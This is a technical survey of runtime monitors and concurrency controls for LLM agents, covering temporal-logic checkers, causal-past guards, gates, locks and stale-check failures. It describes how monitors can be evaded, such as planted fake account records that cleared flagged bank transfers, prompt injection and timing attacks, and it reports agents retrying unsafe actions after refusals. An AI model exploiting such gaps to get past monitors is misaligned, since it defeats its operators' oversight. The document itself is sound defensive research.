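Most monitors for language-model agents don't keep any branches. Like ProbGuard, they take a single sequence of events as input and assume that the events happened in that order. This assumption appears even in the field's definitions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as one finite sequence of actions. The review found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, although the guarantees from monitoring cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

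A single sequence of events is often enough for monitoring one agent that makes one call at a time. A recent alternative for concurrent agents uses no common sequence and lets each agent apply a rule to the events it could have learned about.

### Checking each call before it runs

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call before the runtime carries it out. A developer writes the policy with predicates such as Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists. In a shop's customer-service system, for example, a Before rule can require the agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order. Rules can also refer to the output of an earlier call or the current state of a tool, such as whether the order belongs to that customer.

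Agent-C numbers the events in its trace. Each event records the tool, its input, the relevant tool state just before the call, and the output. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the policy into logical formulas for an SMT solver. The call goes ahead if at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy the policy. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

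Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 adversarial tasks for each setting. With Agent-C, conformance with the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 37.79% conformance without a guardrail and 100% with Agent-C.

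A soundness theorem supports the perfect scores. If the trace satisfies the policy and Agent-C lets a call through, the trace with that call added also satisfies it. The theorem applies only to the trace, so its practical value depends on whether the trace matches what happened.

For a single agent, the formal model requires each call to return its result before the next one begins, so the reordering that Khan found in ToolNode can't occur. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' state. A second agent could violate that assumption, and a benchmark with one agent per task doesn't test it.

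*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a richer language based on linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its rules can also range over data, as in "every file the agent reads must eventually be written back". The same rules can score a finished trace or check a proposed call before it runs. A trace lists the name, arguments, result and position of each call, and the position alone determines which call came first.

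Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model in each setting. They scored compliance as the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. In one setting, when a call broke a rule, the monitor blocked it and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.596 to 0.867, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 0.874 to 0.829.

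Without enforcement, every model did worst on checks of the overall order of its calls, with pass rates from 11.1% to 68.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15.3% of these checks, yet its final answer was correct in 94.4% of runs. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many ordering failures come from shortcuts, such as putting calls that should be sequential into one parallel step.

The same behaviour made effects come out of order in Khan's experiment, but this benchmark couldn't have revealed the consequences because its tools are arithmetic functions with no shared state. The same input gives the same result whenever the call runs. The formal definition also gives every call in a parallel batch its own position, which imposes an order even if the runtime started them all together.

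Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their current rules don't cover coordination between agents, and that their language can't express non-interference between parallel tool calls, where one call doesn't affect the outcome of another. Checking non-interference requires comparing several possible runs, but each of their formulas applies to a single run.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Event order played a small part in the largest test of a temporal-logic monitor on recorded attacks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in metric first-order temporal logic, which can combine the order of events with data and time limits, and checked them with an existing monitor, MonPoly. They extracted the tool calls from runs that other researchers had published, so the monitor could detect violations but not prevent them.

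One set of runs came from AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, such as e-mails. Another came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that lead an agent through harmless-looking tool calls to a harmful one. Five general rules each required approval before one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. A program assigned tools to these types by keywords in their names.

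The rules flagged 347 of the STAC attacks (71.8%). In AgentDojo's runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%). In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, so an online monitor could have intervened in time.

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so a rule fires whenever a risky call occurs. Shuffling the calls wouldn't have changed which runs were flagged, and Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple keyword rule would have given the same verdicts. These figures therefore don't show how well the monitor handles order.

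This happens because AgentDojo's user gives one instruction at the start and never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, where the user and the agent converse, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before a call that changes data.

Order does matter for a more specific rule about bank transfers, which flags a transfer unless the payee has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. In the banking tasks, this rule flagged 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2% for the general rule about moving money, but its false alarm rate was 24.0% instead of 44.0%. The false alarm rates are based on only 25 harmless runs, although a larger comparison that pooled 700 runs from many models also found fewer false alarms with the specific rule.

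An attacker can defeat this rule by planting a line that looks like an account record. One such line made the monitor clear 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had issued. None of the planted lines worked against the new rule, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still succeed.

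The improved rule uses the kind of evidence that causal order depends on. The result of a lookup is linked to that lookup, much as the receipt of a message is linked to its sending. A line's earlier position in the log does not by itself link it to anything the agent did.

The published runs record the order of calls but no times, so Kekatos and colleagues had to test time limits on logs they wrote themselves. In one, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after the user consented and rejected the same export made after 48 hours, because consent expired after 24 hours. They propose that future datasets record twelve fields per event, including a timestamp and the actor.

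With a reliable bound on clock skew, those two fields would let a monitor order many events from different agents. But the proposed fields don't include a vector clock or separate start and end times, so a monitor could still put overlapping calls in the wrong order.

### The backup policy with a misleading log

Suppose agent 1's deletion waits in a queue until agent 2's rotation is under way. The effects occur in the order crde, which is a breach, but a log ordered by when the actions were issued lists cdre.

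An engineer could write the policy for all three monitors. In AgentLTL, the engineer would have to define predicates that test the call at a given position, because the built-in ones apply to the whole trace.

| Monitor | A suitable rule | Result for the log cdre |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | When the model proposes a deletion, no rotation may be running | Allows the deletion |
| AgentLTL | After a rotation starts, no deletion may occur until it ends | Full compliance |
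| MonPoly | No deletion may occur if a rotation has started and not ended | No violation |

AgentLTL, MonPoly and Agent-C all miss the breach. The first two miss it because the log has the wrong order. Agent-C can query the backup system directly, and the answer is correct at that moment because the rotation hasn't begun, but Agent 2 then starts the rotation while the deletion is still in the queue. The recorded trace satisfies the rule, so the soundness theorem still holds. The failure comes from the assumption that no other process changes the state.

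If the finished log wrongly lists crde instead, AgentLTL and MonPoly raise a false alarm.

Agent-C and AgentLTL allow for uncertainty about the future. Agent-C accepts a call if some continuation of the run would comply with the rules, and AgentLTL postpones checking a rule that can be settled only when the run ends. Neither method has a verdict such as "undecided" for uncertainty about what has already happened.

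Agent-C's solver offers one way to add such a verdict. Its formulas currently fix every past event at a numbered position. An engineer could replace those positions with what is known about the order and have the solver search for one order that satisfies the policy and another that violates it, as Ganguly and colleagues do for blockchains. But their running times suggest this could be too slow for Agent-C, which has to call the solver every time the model proposes an action.

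### Deciding from the causal past

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a logic, CPL, that does not use a shared log. CPL is part of ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer describes a whole workflow and the software derives a separate program for each agent. Every branch or loop has an owner, the agent that decides which way to continue. The owner can base that decision on a CPL rule, called a guard, which it evaluates using only events in its causal past.

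Bollig's main example is a code review. An Orchestrator sends a proposed change to a TestRunner and a Security agent, which work in parallel. A Committer decides whether to merge the change into the main code. The reviewers can send updates after their first report, so a change that has passed the required tests may fail a later one.

The Committer may merge only if its guard is true. The guard has these conditions:

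- The latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer concerns the same version of the change as the merge proposal.
- In the TestRunner's history up to that event, the tests have passed, and the status hasn't been "failed" or "pending" since.
- The corresponding conditions hold for the Security agent, whose status must have been "cleared", and neither "critical" nor "pending" since.

Checking the version prevents the Committer from accepting a result for older code. The status "pending" marks the start of a new review, so a pass from the previous review no longer counts. Suppose the TestRunner reviews version 2 and then version 3:

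| TestRunner event | Status | Test condition at this event |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on version 2 | pending | false |
| Required tests pass | passed | true |
| Runs an additional test | checking | true |
| Finds an error | failed | false |
| Starts on version 3 | pending | false |

In the run that Bollig describes, the Committer has received the report of the pass and then the merge proposal. The TestRunner has meanwhile found an error, but its message about the error is still in transit. The latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer is therefore the pass, so the guard is true and the Committer merges the change.

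### The latest-visible operator

The guard relies on an operator written @. For an agent B, the expression @B(φ) evaluates the condition φ at B's latest event in the causal past of the current one. In symbols, for a current event e, that event is

last_B(e) = max { f : f is an event of B and f → e or f = e }.

The maximum is unique because each agent's events have a fixed order. The expression @B.x is the value of the variable x at the same event. The operator "since" is then evaluated over the history of a single agent, so the test condition above has the form @TestRunner(… since status = passed).

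If no event of B is visible yet, @B(φ) is false, so it matters where a guard places its negation. Before any report has arrived, the condition "the latest visible status is something other than failed" is false and blocks the merge. The condition "it is not the case that the latest visible status is failed" is true then, and would allow the merge even before the tests had started. Bollig's guard avoids this problem by requiring a visible pass.

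The result also depends on whether "since" is inside or outside the operator. Suppose the TestRunner's status changes from passed to failed to checking, and the Committer learns of the first and last statuses but receives no message in between. Bollig's guard, which has "since" inside the operator, checks the TestRunner's own history, which includes the failure, and blocks the merge. If "since" is outside, the guard is evaluated over the Committer's history. At the Committer's events, the latest visible status was first "passed" and then "checking", so this version of the guard is true.

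Bollig gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, short descriptions of two workflows and had it write each one three times. It made this mistake in one attempt at the task that needed "since", putting the operator in the wrong place, but it found the error through its own tests and corrected the program. All six finished programs worked. The sample is tiny, and neither task tested whether the agent could tell one review from the next, which the code-review guard has to do.

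### What the messages carry

An agent can evaluate these rules without receiving the other agents' full histories. Its monitor stores a vector clock and, for each agent, the results of all the rules and their parts at that agent's latest visible event. It also stores the values of any variables that the rules read from other agents, such as the version under review. The monitor attaches all of this to every message its agent sends, including ZipperGen's coordination messages.

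When a message arrives, the receiving monitor takes these steps:

1. For each agent whose counter in the message is higher than its own, it copies that agent's stored results and variables from the message.
2. It replaces every counter in its clock with the larger of the two values.
3. It keeps its agent's previous results for reference, adds 1 to its agent's own counter and updates its agent's variables.
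4. It evaluates every rule, starting with the smallest parts, and stores the new results.

An event that isn't a receipt needs only the last two steps. The previous results are enough to evaluate "since" without a stored history. "a since b" is true if b is true now, or if a is true now and "a since b" was true at the agent's previous event. The TestRunner can therefore pass on the relevant part of its test history as a single true-or-false value.

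Results can also reach an agent through other agents. If the TestRunner reports an error to the Orchestrator, the Orchestrator's next message to the Committer carries the TestRunner's newer results, even if its text doesn't mention the tests. If two messages arrive in the wrong order, the older one can't overwrite newer results, because its counters for other agents are no higher than the receiver's.

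Bollig proves that immediately after a monitor using this procedure processes an event, its result for every rule matches the rule's formal definition at that event. The proof first shows that each counter gives the number of that agent's events in the causal past. When an agent receives a message, every visible event of a third agent was already visible either to the receiver or to the sender when it sent the message. The sender and receiver each see an unbroken series of the third agent's events, starting with the first, so together they see the longer of the two series. Taking the larger counter is therefore correct, and the stored results that go with it belong to the latest visible event. The rest of the proof goes through the parts of a rule one by one.

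Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem and its main definitions, but not the Python code that runs in ZipperGen. The theorem assumes that each agent's variables are correct. If a test times out but the TestRunner records a pass, the monitor will relay the wrong status.

Like any method based on causal order, CPL also misses influence that does not travel through recorded messages. If the Committer's language model reads about the failure in a shared file, the guard still treats the tests as passed unless the file also carries the monitor's data.

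### How much the method costs

Bollig measured the monitor's processing time in Python and the amount of data it adds to each message. The first row below shows the results for the code-review guard. The other rows are for artificial rules built from simple comparisons.

| Test | Agents | Comparisons | Variables | Time per receipt | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | – | 1 | 0.072 ms | 1.2 KB |
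| Few agents | 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 ms | 1.1 KB |
| Many agents | 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
| Short rule | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 ms | 1.9 KB |
| Long rule | 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 ms | 14.1 KB |
| Long rule, one variable | 8 | 128 | 1 | 1.448 ms | 27.3 KB |
| Long rule, many variables | 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

In the code review, event times ranged from 0.047 ms for local events to 0.069 ms for sends. These times exclude encoding and transmitting messages, storing the runtime's state and processing the messages' content. They therefore show that evaluating the rules is fast, but not how much the monitor would slow down a working system. The extra data is far larger than the five bits that SafePar needs for its agent policy, although SafePar checks simpler properties of a task's structure.

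In this test, the data grows by about 0.5 KB for each additional agent. At that rate, a group of 1,200 agents, like the one METR investigated, would add over 600 KB to every message. Bollig notes that the monitor could leave out clock entries for agents that no rule refers to. The artificial rules refer to only one agent, so this should remove much of the growth in this test. It would help less if the rules referred to most of the group.

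### Possible orders and available knowledge

Causal Past Logic (CPL) and the lattice of consistent cuts are both based on causal order. A monitor searches the lattice to determine whether something could have happened in some interleaving, whereas a CPL guard determines what an agent can know when it makes a decision.

In the code review, no chain of messages connects the TestRunner's discovery of the error to the merge, in either direction, so the two events are concurrent. Some interleavings violate the policy "never merge a change after a test has failed", and others don't. An observer who later collects all the events but has no useful clock information must therefore report "undecided", whereas the Committer's guard evaluates to true.

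A guard has the same value in every interleaving, because it depends only on events in the owner's causal past and on each agent's own order of events. The monitor therefore doesn't need to keep a set of states or run a search. For 32 agents with ten unordered events each, the lattice has about 2 × 10³³ cuts, while the CPL monitor in Bollig's test attached 17 KB to each message. The monitor avoids this work by limiting what the rules can express, since a guard can't refer to events concurrent with the decision.

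One objection is that the guard allowed the Committer to merge faulty code after the TestRunner had already found the error. Bollig himself points out that a monitor using a log ordered by sending time would have blocked the merge.

The Committer can't use information that hasn't reached it. Up to the decision, its messages and steps are the same as in a run where the additional test succeeds, so any rule it evaluates from this information must give the same answer in both runs. A central log has the same limitation, because a report of the failure must reach the log before the decision. If that report is delayed too, the central monitor also allows the merge, and people see the correct order only when they read the log afterwards.

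The reply defends the monitor convincingly, but it doesn't make the merge safe. The guard enforces the rule "merge only if no failure is visible to the Committer", which is weaker than "never merge a change that has failed a test". A team that can easily undo a merge may accept the weaker rule. A stricter guard could require the TestRunner to report that all testing of this version has finished, after which no later failure could be in transit. The Committer would then merge later, or never if that report got lost.

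The backup policy is harder to enforce this way. Suppose agent 1 may delete data only if agent 2's latest visible status is "idle". Before any message arrives, the guard is false and agent 1 keeps the data. After agent 2 reports the end of the rotation, the guard is true, and the causal order shows that the first rotation ended before the deletion. But agent 2 may have started a second rotation since sending that message, in which case the guard is still true and the deletion can take effect while the new backup is incomplete. Agent 1 can rely on the report only if something prevents agent 2 from starting another rotation until the deletion finishes.

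## Blocking, waiting or imposing an order

Suppose agent 1 has checked the backup and asks to delete old data. Agent 2 last reported being idle but may have started a rotation since, so the monitor's state set is {idle, rotating}. Applying the update rule to the proposed deletion gives {idle, violated}. The monitor can leave its verdict on a past event "undecided" until more evidence arrives, but it has to answer agent 1's request.

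| Response | If agent 2 is idle | If agent 2 is rotating |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any possible state is unsafe | Needless refusal | No breach |
| Allow if any possible state is safe | Deletion goes ahead | Breach |
| Wait for more events | Delay | Delay, and another rotation may start before the deletion |
| Take a lock that rotations also need | Deletion goes ahead, and agent 2 can't start a rotation until it ends | Agent 1 waits for the rotation to end |

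A monitor that blocks deletions whenever it is in doubt prevents every breach, as long as the state set contains the real state when the deletion takes effect. But if agent 2 seldom reports, the set nearly always contains "rotating", and agent 1 may never be able to delete anything. If the monitor instead allows deletions when in doubt, it never stops a safe one, but it lets through every breach that it can't prove in advance.

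If an operator can justify a probability p that agent 2 is rotating, the monitor can compare the expected harm of blocking and allowing the deletion. If a breach is L times as harmful as a needless refusal, blocking causes less expected harm when pL > 1 − p. For a one-hour rotation each day, p is 1/24, the figure used earlier, so the monitor should allow the deletion when L is 10 and block it when L is 1,000. If an attacker can time the deletion, the monitor should assume that p is 1.

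Agent 1 can't confirm that agent 2 is currently idle just by waiting, because each new report may be out of date when it arrives. Waiting is enough only for conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "agent 2 has shut down for good". Agent 1 needs a lock for any condition that can change.

### What a gate can guarantee

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates, programs that receive each proposed action and allow it, block it or substitute another. Ray assumes that an allowed action cannot be undone. A gate enforces a policy if no run breaks the policy and every run that would have complied without the gate goes through unchanged.

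A gate can enforce a safety policy if it can determine every fact the policy refers to and compute which actions would break the policy. It follows the policy automaton and blocks any action that leads to the violated state. Ray proves that a gate can't enforce any other kind of policy. For example, a rule might require that every payment eventually have a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may alter a run that would have complied. A program that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule. A monitor that can wait can therefore enforce more policies than one that must decide immediately, provided that the delay does no harm.

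In the backup example, the gate can't determine whether agent 2 is idle or rotating, so its answer is wrong in one of the two cases. No gate with this information can meet both of Ray's requirements. Ray doesn't model unknown event order separately, but the argument applies to missing information of any kind.

For a single decision, Ray uses a standard result from statistics to find the lowest possible rate of needless refusals for any given rate of missed breaches. Suppose agent 2's latest status message reads "rotating" 90% of the time when the agent is rotating and 5% of the time when it is idle. A gate that blocks only on "rotating" misses 10% of breaches and refuses 5% of safe deletions. To halve the misses, it must also block half of the "idle" messages at random, which raises needless refusals to 52.5%. To miss none, it must block every deletion. No program can do better with the same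 messages, so the operator needs better information to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

When a gate makes several decisions, remembering earlier information can help. In a two-step model with a 5% limit on unsafe runs, Ray calculated an expected cost of 0.551 for a gate that used its whole history and 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step.

Blocking an action can also change what an agent does next. Ray gives an example of two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops safely while the other proposes a new violation, so the downsides of a gate can't be determined from logs of runs without one. In a test with a small language-model agent, one gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. It also blocked 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks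 with and without this gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it.

### Checks that expire before the effect

A gate that handles one request at a time orders the requests, but their effects can still happen in a different order, as they did in Khan's ToolNode experiment. To prevent this, after approving agent 1's deletion, the gate would have to hold back agent 2's rotation until it had confirmation that the deletion was over.

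A check made before an action can go out of date in the same way. This caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, in conventional automation that used no language models. Several copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. According to AWS, one copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a newer plan. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the newer plan with its older one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that a clean-up step then deleted the old plan and with it every address for the service in that region. InfoQ (2025) quotes AWS as saying that it had disabled the automation worldwide and would fix the race condition before switching it back on.

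An attacker can create such a gap on purpose. *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for agents that carry out long tasks, includes attacks that exploit timing to make an agent act on outdated information.

Repeating the check just before the action leaves less time for the condition to change, but it can still change. To prevent this, the system that carries out the action has to test the condition and act in one indivisible step, or keep the condition from changing until the action is over.

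### Outdated but still safe

A simple way to guard against an expired check is to refuse an action if anything relevant has changed since the agent looked, but this can also block safe actions. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both errors, blocking safe actions and allowing unsafe ones, with a test system called ShiftGuard. It covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role.

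ShiftGuard pairs harmful changes with harmless ones and applies every kind of check to the same proposals. In one operation, an agent proposes to promote a data snapshot, which must have passed validation, but another program changes the snapshot's record before the agent's write. Promotion is unsafe if the snapshot has now failed validation. It is still safe if the other program has only updated an audit number, even though the record has a new version number.

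The main trials ran on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and used scripted proposals instead of a live model. The other program made its change at the worst possible moment, between the check and the write if there was a gap between them. The trials tested each policy on 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

| Policy | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Refusals after harmless changes | Safely completed, share of all decisions |
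|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Refuse if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Test the safety conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
| Check permission in another system, then write | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

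With this timing, a separate check worked no better than no check. Testing the conditions during the write avoided both errors because the database evaluated the relevant facts at the moment of the change. Locking the record allowed even more actions to complete, since the other program had to wait and its harmful change came too late to interfere. The 9.1% came from cases where someone withdrew a permission after the check in the other system.

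With random timing, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, so the 45.5% measures how vulnerable the method is rather than how often it fails in practice. A rare failure may be acceptable for a reversible edit but is harder to accept for a deletion, especially if an attacker can time an action to fall between the check and the write.

The version check also depends on whether the model or the runtime supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the database compared the record with the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when it used the number the runtime had recorded during the agent's read. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number matched the record's new version after a harmful change,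 so the check passed. The models' stated confidence predicted unsafe actions little better than chance.

The zeros in the table apply only to conditions the engineers had written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that those conditions didn't cover, and the database allowed all five in every trial. In one, which was similar to the backup example, an agent started to rotate a credential although another rotation had begun since it looked. The version check stopped this one because the other rotation had changed the same record. It didn't stop an agent from deleting a file that had just acquired a new user, because that information was in another database table.

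Adding a search of the other table to the deletion did not reliably protect files in use. The database could take its snapshot of that table just before the new entry became final, and it deleted a file that was still in use in all 100 overlapping trials. Making both programs lock the file's record first prevented this, because the deletion then waited for the new entry and did not go ahead. In trials without a conflict, locking raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

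In the backup example, a condition in the deletion command protects the data only if the database can check, as part of the deletion, that no rotation is running, and if every rotation records that it is running before it touches a backup. Otherwise both agents need to use the same lock.

Zheng and colleagues also tested what models proposed after a refusal, in cases where every retry was unsafe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when they were given the current record and the exact condition that had failed. A gate that gives a precise reason for each refusal can thus avoid some of the later trouble that Ray describes.

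### Locks, snapshots and sequencing

A lock removes interleavings by letting only one agent at a time perform a group of steps. If agent 2 holds the lock from r to e and agent 1 holds it only for d, the deletion can't fall within a rotation, which removes the two breaches, crde and rcde. If agent 1 also holds the lock from its check to its deletion, only cdre and recd remain, so the check can't go out of date either.

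The holder must keep the lock until the effect is over, which may be after the agent replies. If the deletion request times out and agent 1 releases the lock, the server may still carry out the deletion during the next rotation. Mansoor and colleagues have their wrapper check for the effect after a wait before it retries. They also attach a key to each request so that servers that support such keys perform a repeated request only once. The key prevents a second deletion, but the first could still happen after the lock is released. While the result is unknown, the runtime has to keep the lock or get the server to cancel the request.

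Snapshot isolation lets agents work at the same time. Each operation reads from a fixed view of the data, and the runtime checks for conflicts with changes made by others before the operation's own changes become final. If it finds one, the operation fails and the agent has to start again. Khan recommends serializable snapshot isolation, a form in which the runtime checks everything the operation has read.

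Suppose agent 1 reads the rotation status during its check, and the runtime verifies in the same step as the deletion that the status hasn't changed since. This rules out crde and cred, where a rotation starts after the check. It doesn't rule out rcde, because the status is "rotating" at both the check and the deletion. The runtime must also apply the policy to the value that agent 1 read. It must do both before releasing the deletion, because the deletion can't be undone if the runtime finds a conflict later.

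Khan found a gap in the ordinary form of snapshot isolation, which doesn't check operations that only read. In 3 of 100 sessions of one task, an agent read a support ticket and passed its decision to the next agent, but the ticket had meanwhile been changed by its author. Because the first agent hadn't written anything, no check ran and the outdated decision went through.

Commit sequencing controls when effects become final. The tools can work in parallel, but the runtime releases each effect only after the work for that call and all earlier calls is done. If three calls finish their work after five, two and three seconds, the runtime releases all three effects after five seconds, in the order of the calls. Khan proves that this preserves the intended order whatever the delays. Commit sequencing requires tools that can prepare an effect without releasing it. A tool that sends an e-mail as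 soon as it runs can't do this, so the runtime has to wait for it to finish before starting the next call.

Sequencing fixes the order within one agent's batch of calls. It doesn't stop a rotation by another agent from falling between two of them.

### What was tested, and what it cost

Khan's methods have computer-checked proofs, but the tests behind them differ in how realistic they are.

| Method | Fault it prevents | How Khan tested it |
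|---|---|---|
| Locking and snapshot isolation | Acting on a value that another agent has overwritten | Live sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Cancelling dependent operations | Keeping a result based on a withdrawn one | Replays of content from live sessions with three models |
| Commit sequencing | Effects in the wrong order | Artificial schedules, plus real call orders with stand-in tools |
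| Fixing the list of tools at the start | Calling a tool that has since been removed or changed | Artificial schedules |

In the replays, a supervising model had withdrawn a plan in 120 of 600 sessions. A result based on the withdrawn plan survived in all 120 without protection and in none with it. Because protection cancelled these results, the second agent's work survived in only 80% of all sessions.

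The overhead of snapshot isolation was too small to detect when Khan compared the average costs of separate live sessions. In a more sensitive comparison of 30 matched sessions with GPT-4o, snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens, the units in which providers bill text, on a task where one agent planned and another carried out the plan. The runtime aborted commits at a preset rate of 5% in these sessions, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how often real agents conflict. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of aborted operations, at about one repeated generation per abort. When 14% of operations aborted, the overhead was about 15%.

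Locking added a clear cost only on the support-ticket task, where three agents worked in a chain. The average cost per session rose from 0.32 to 0.52 US cents with GPT-4o and from 1.24 to 2.77 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan gives the upper limits as 1.6 and 2.3 times the unprotected cost. With Claude, the median session time also rose from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. Each ratio compares the same model with and without locking, and the data don't explain why the ratios differ between models.

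The costs look lower than they are because they leave out lost work. On a task where an editor and a reviewer changed the same document, both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session. Each session still cost about the same, because the provider had already charged for the discarded text. An operator who needs both contributions has to pay for another attempt.

### Imposing an order or tracking them all

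Tracking possible orders doesn't slow the agents down, but it may leave the monitor with a request it can't decide on and can't safely allow. Imposing an order removes that uncertainty before the agents act, but it prevents some work from running in parallel. Five calls that take one, two, three, four and five seconds finish in five seconds if they run together and in fifteen if each waits for the last. The delay also depends on which action goes first, since a deletion may have to wait an hour for a rotation, while a rotation waits only seconds for a deletion.

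The delay from locking depends largely on how long agents hold their locks. A language model may take minutes to decide what to do, and if it holds the lock while deciding, no other agent can use the backups. It is usually better to let the model prepare its request first, then take the lock, repeat the check and delete. The preparation may be wasted, but the lock lasts only for the check and the deletion.

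Locks can also cause deadlock. If agent 1 holds the backup lock and needs the catalogue lock, while agent 2 holds the catalogue lock and needs the backup lock, neither can continue. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every agent to take locks in the same fixed order, but an agent that plans as it goes may not know in advance which locks it will need. A time limit on each lock ends the deadlock, but a lock may then expire before a slow deletion request reaches the server, so the server has to recognise and reject requests made under an expired lock. Khan proves that the protected runtimes avoid certain faults, but not that every agent eventually finishes its work.

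A harder limit is that a lock works only if everyone who can start a rotation has to take it. An administrator with direct access to the server may be able to bypass it, and an outside company's storage service may not support locks or conditional deletions. The monitor must then include the administrator's or the service's actions as unobserved steps, which enlarges the state set again.

The two approaches work well together in systems under one operator, who can reserve locks for irreversible actions that conflict with one another and track the rest. The locks also reduce the computation needed for tracking. If ten agents each hold the same lock throughout their ten events, the number of possible interleavings falls from about 2.36 × 10⁹² to 10!, or about 3.6 million, even if the log doesn't record which agent held the lock when.

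When an operator can't impose an order, they can often change the action instead. Ray's gates may substitute a safe action for the one proposed. This doesn't let them enforce any additional policies, but it can reduce the harm from needless refusals. For example, the runtime could move the old data to a holding area, where anyone can restore it, instead of deleting it. Permanent deletion still has to wait until the operator can rule out a rotation, but agent 1 can keep working in the meantime.
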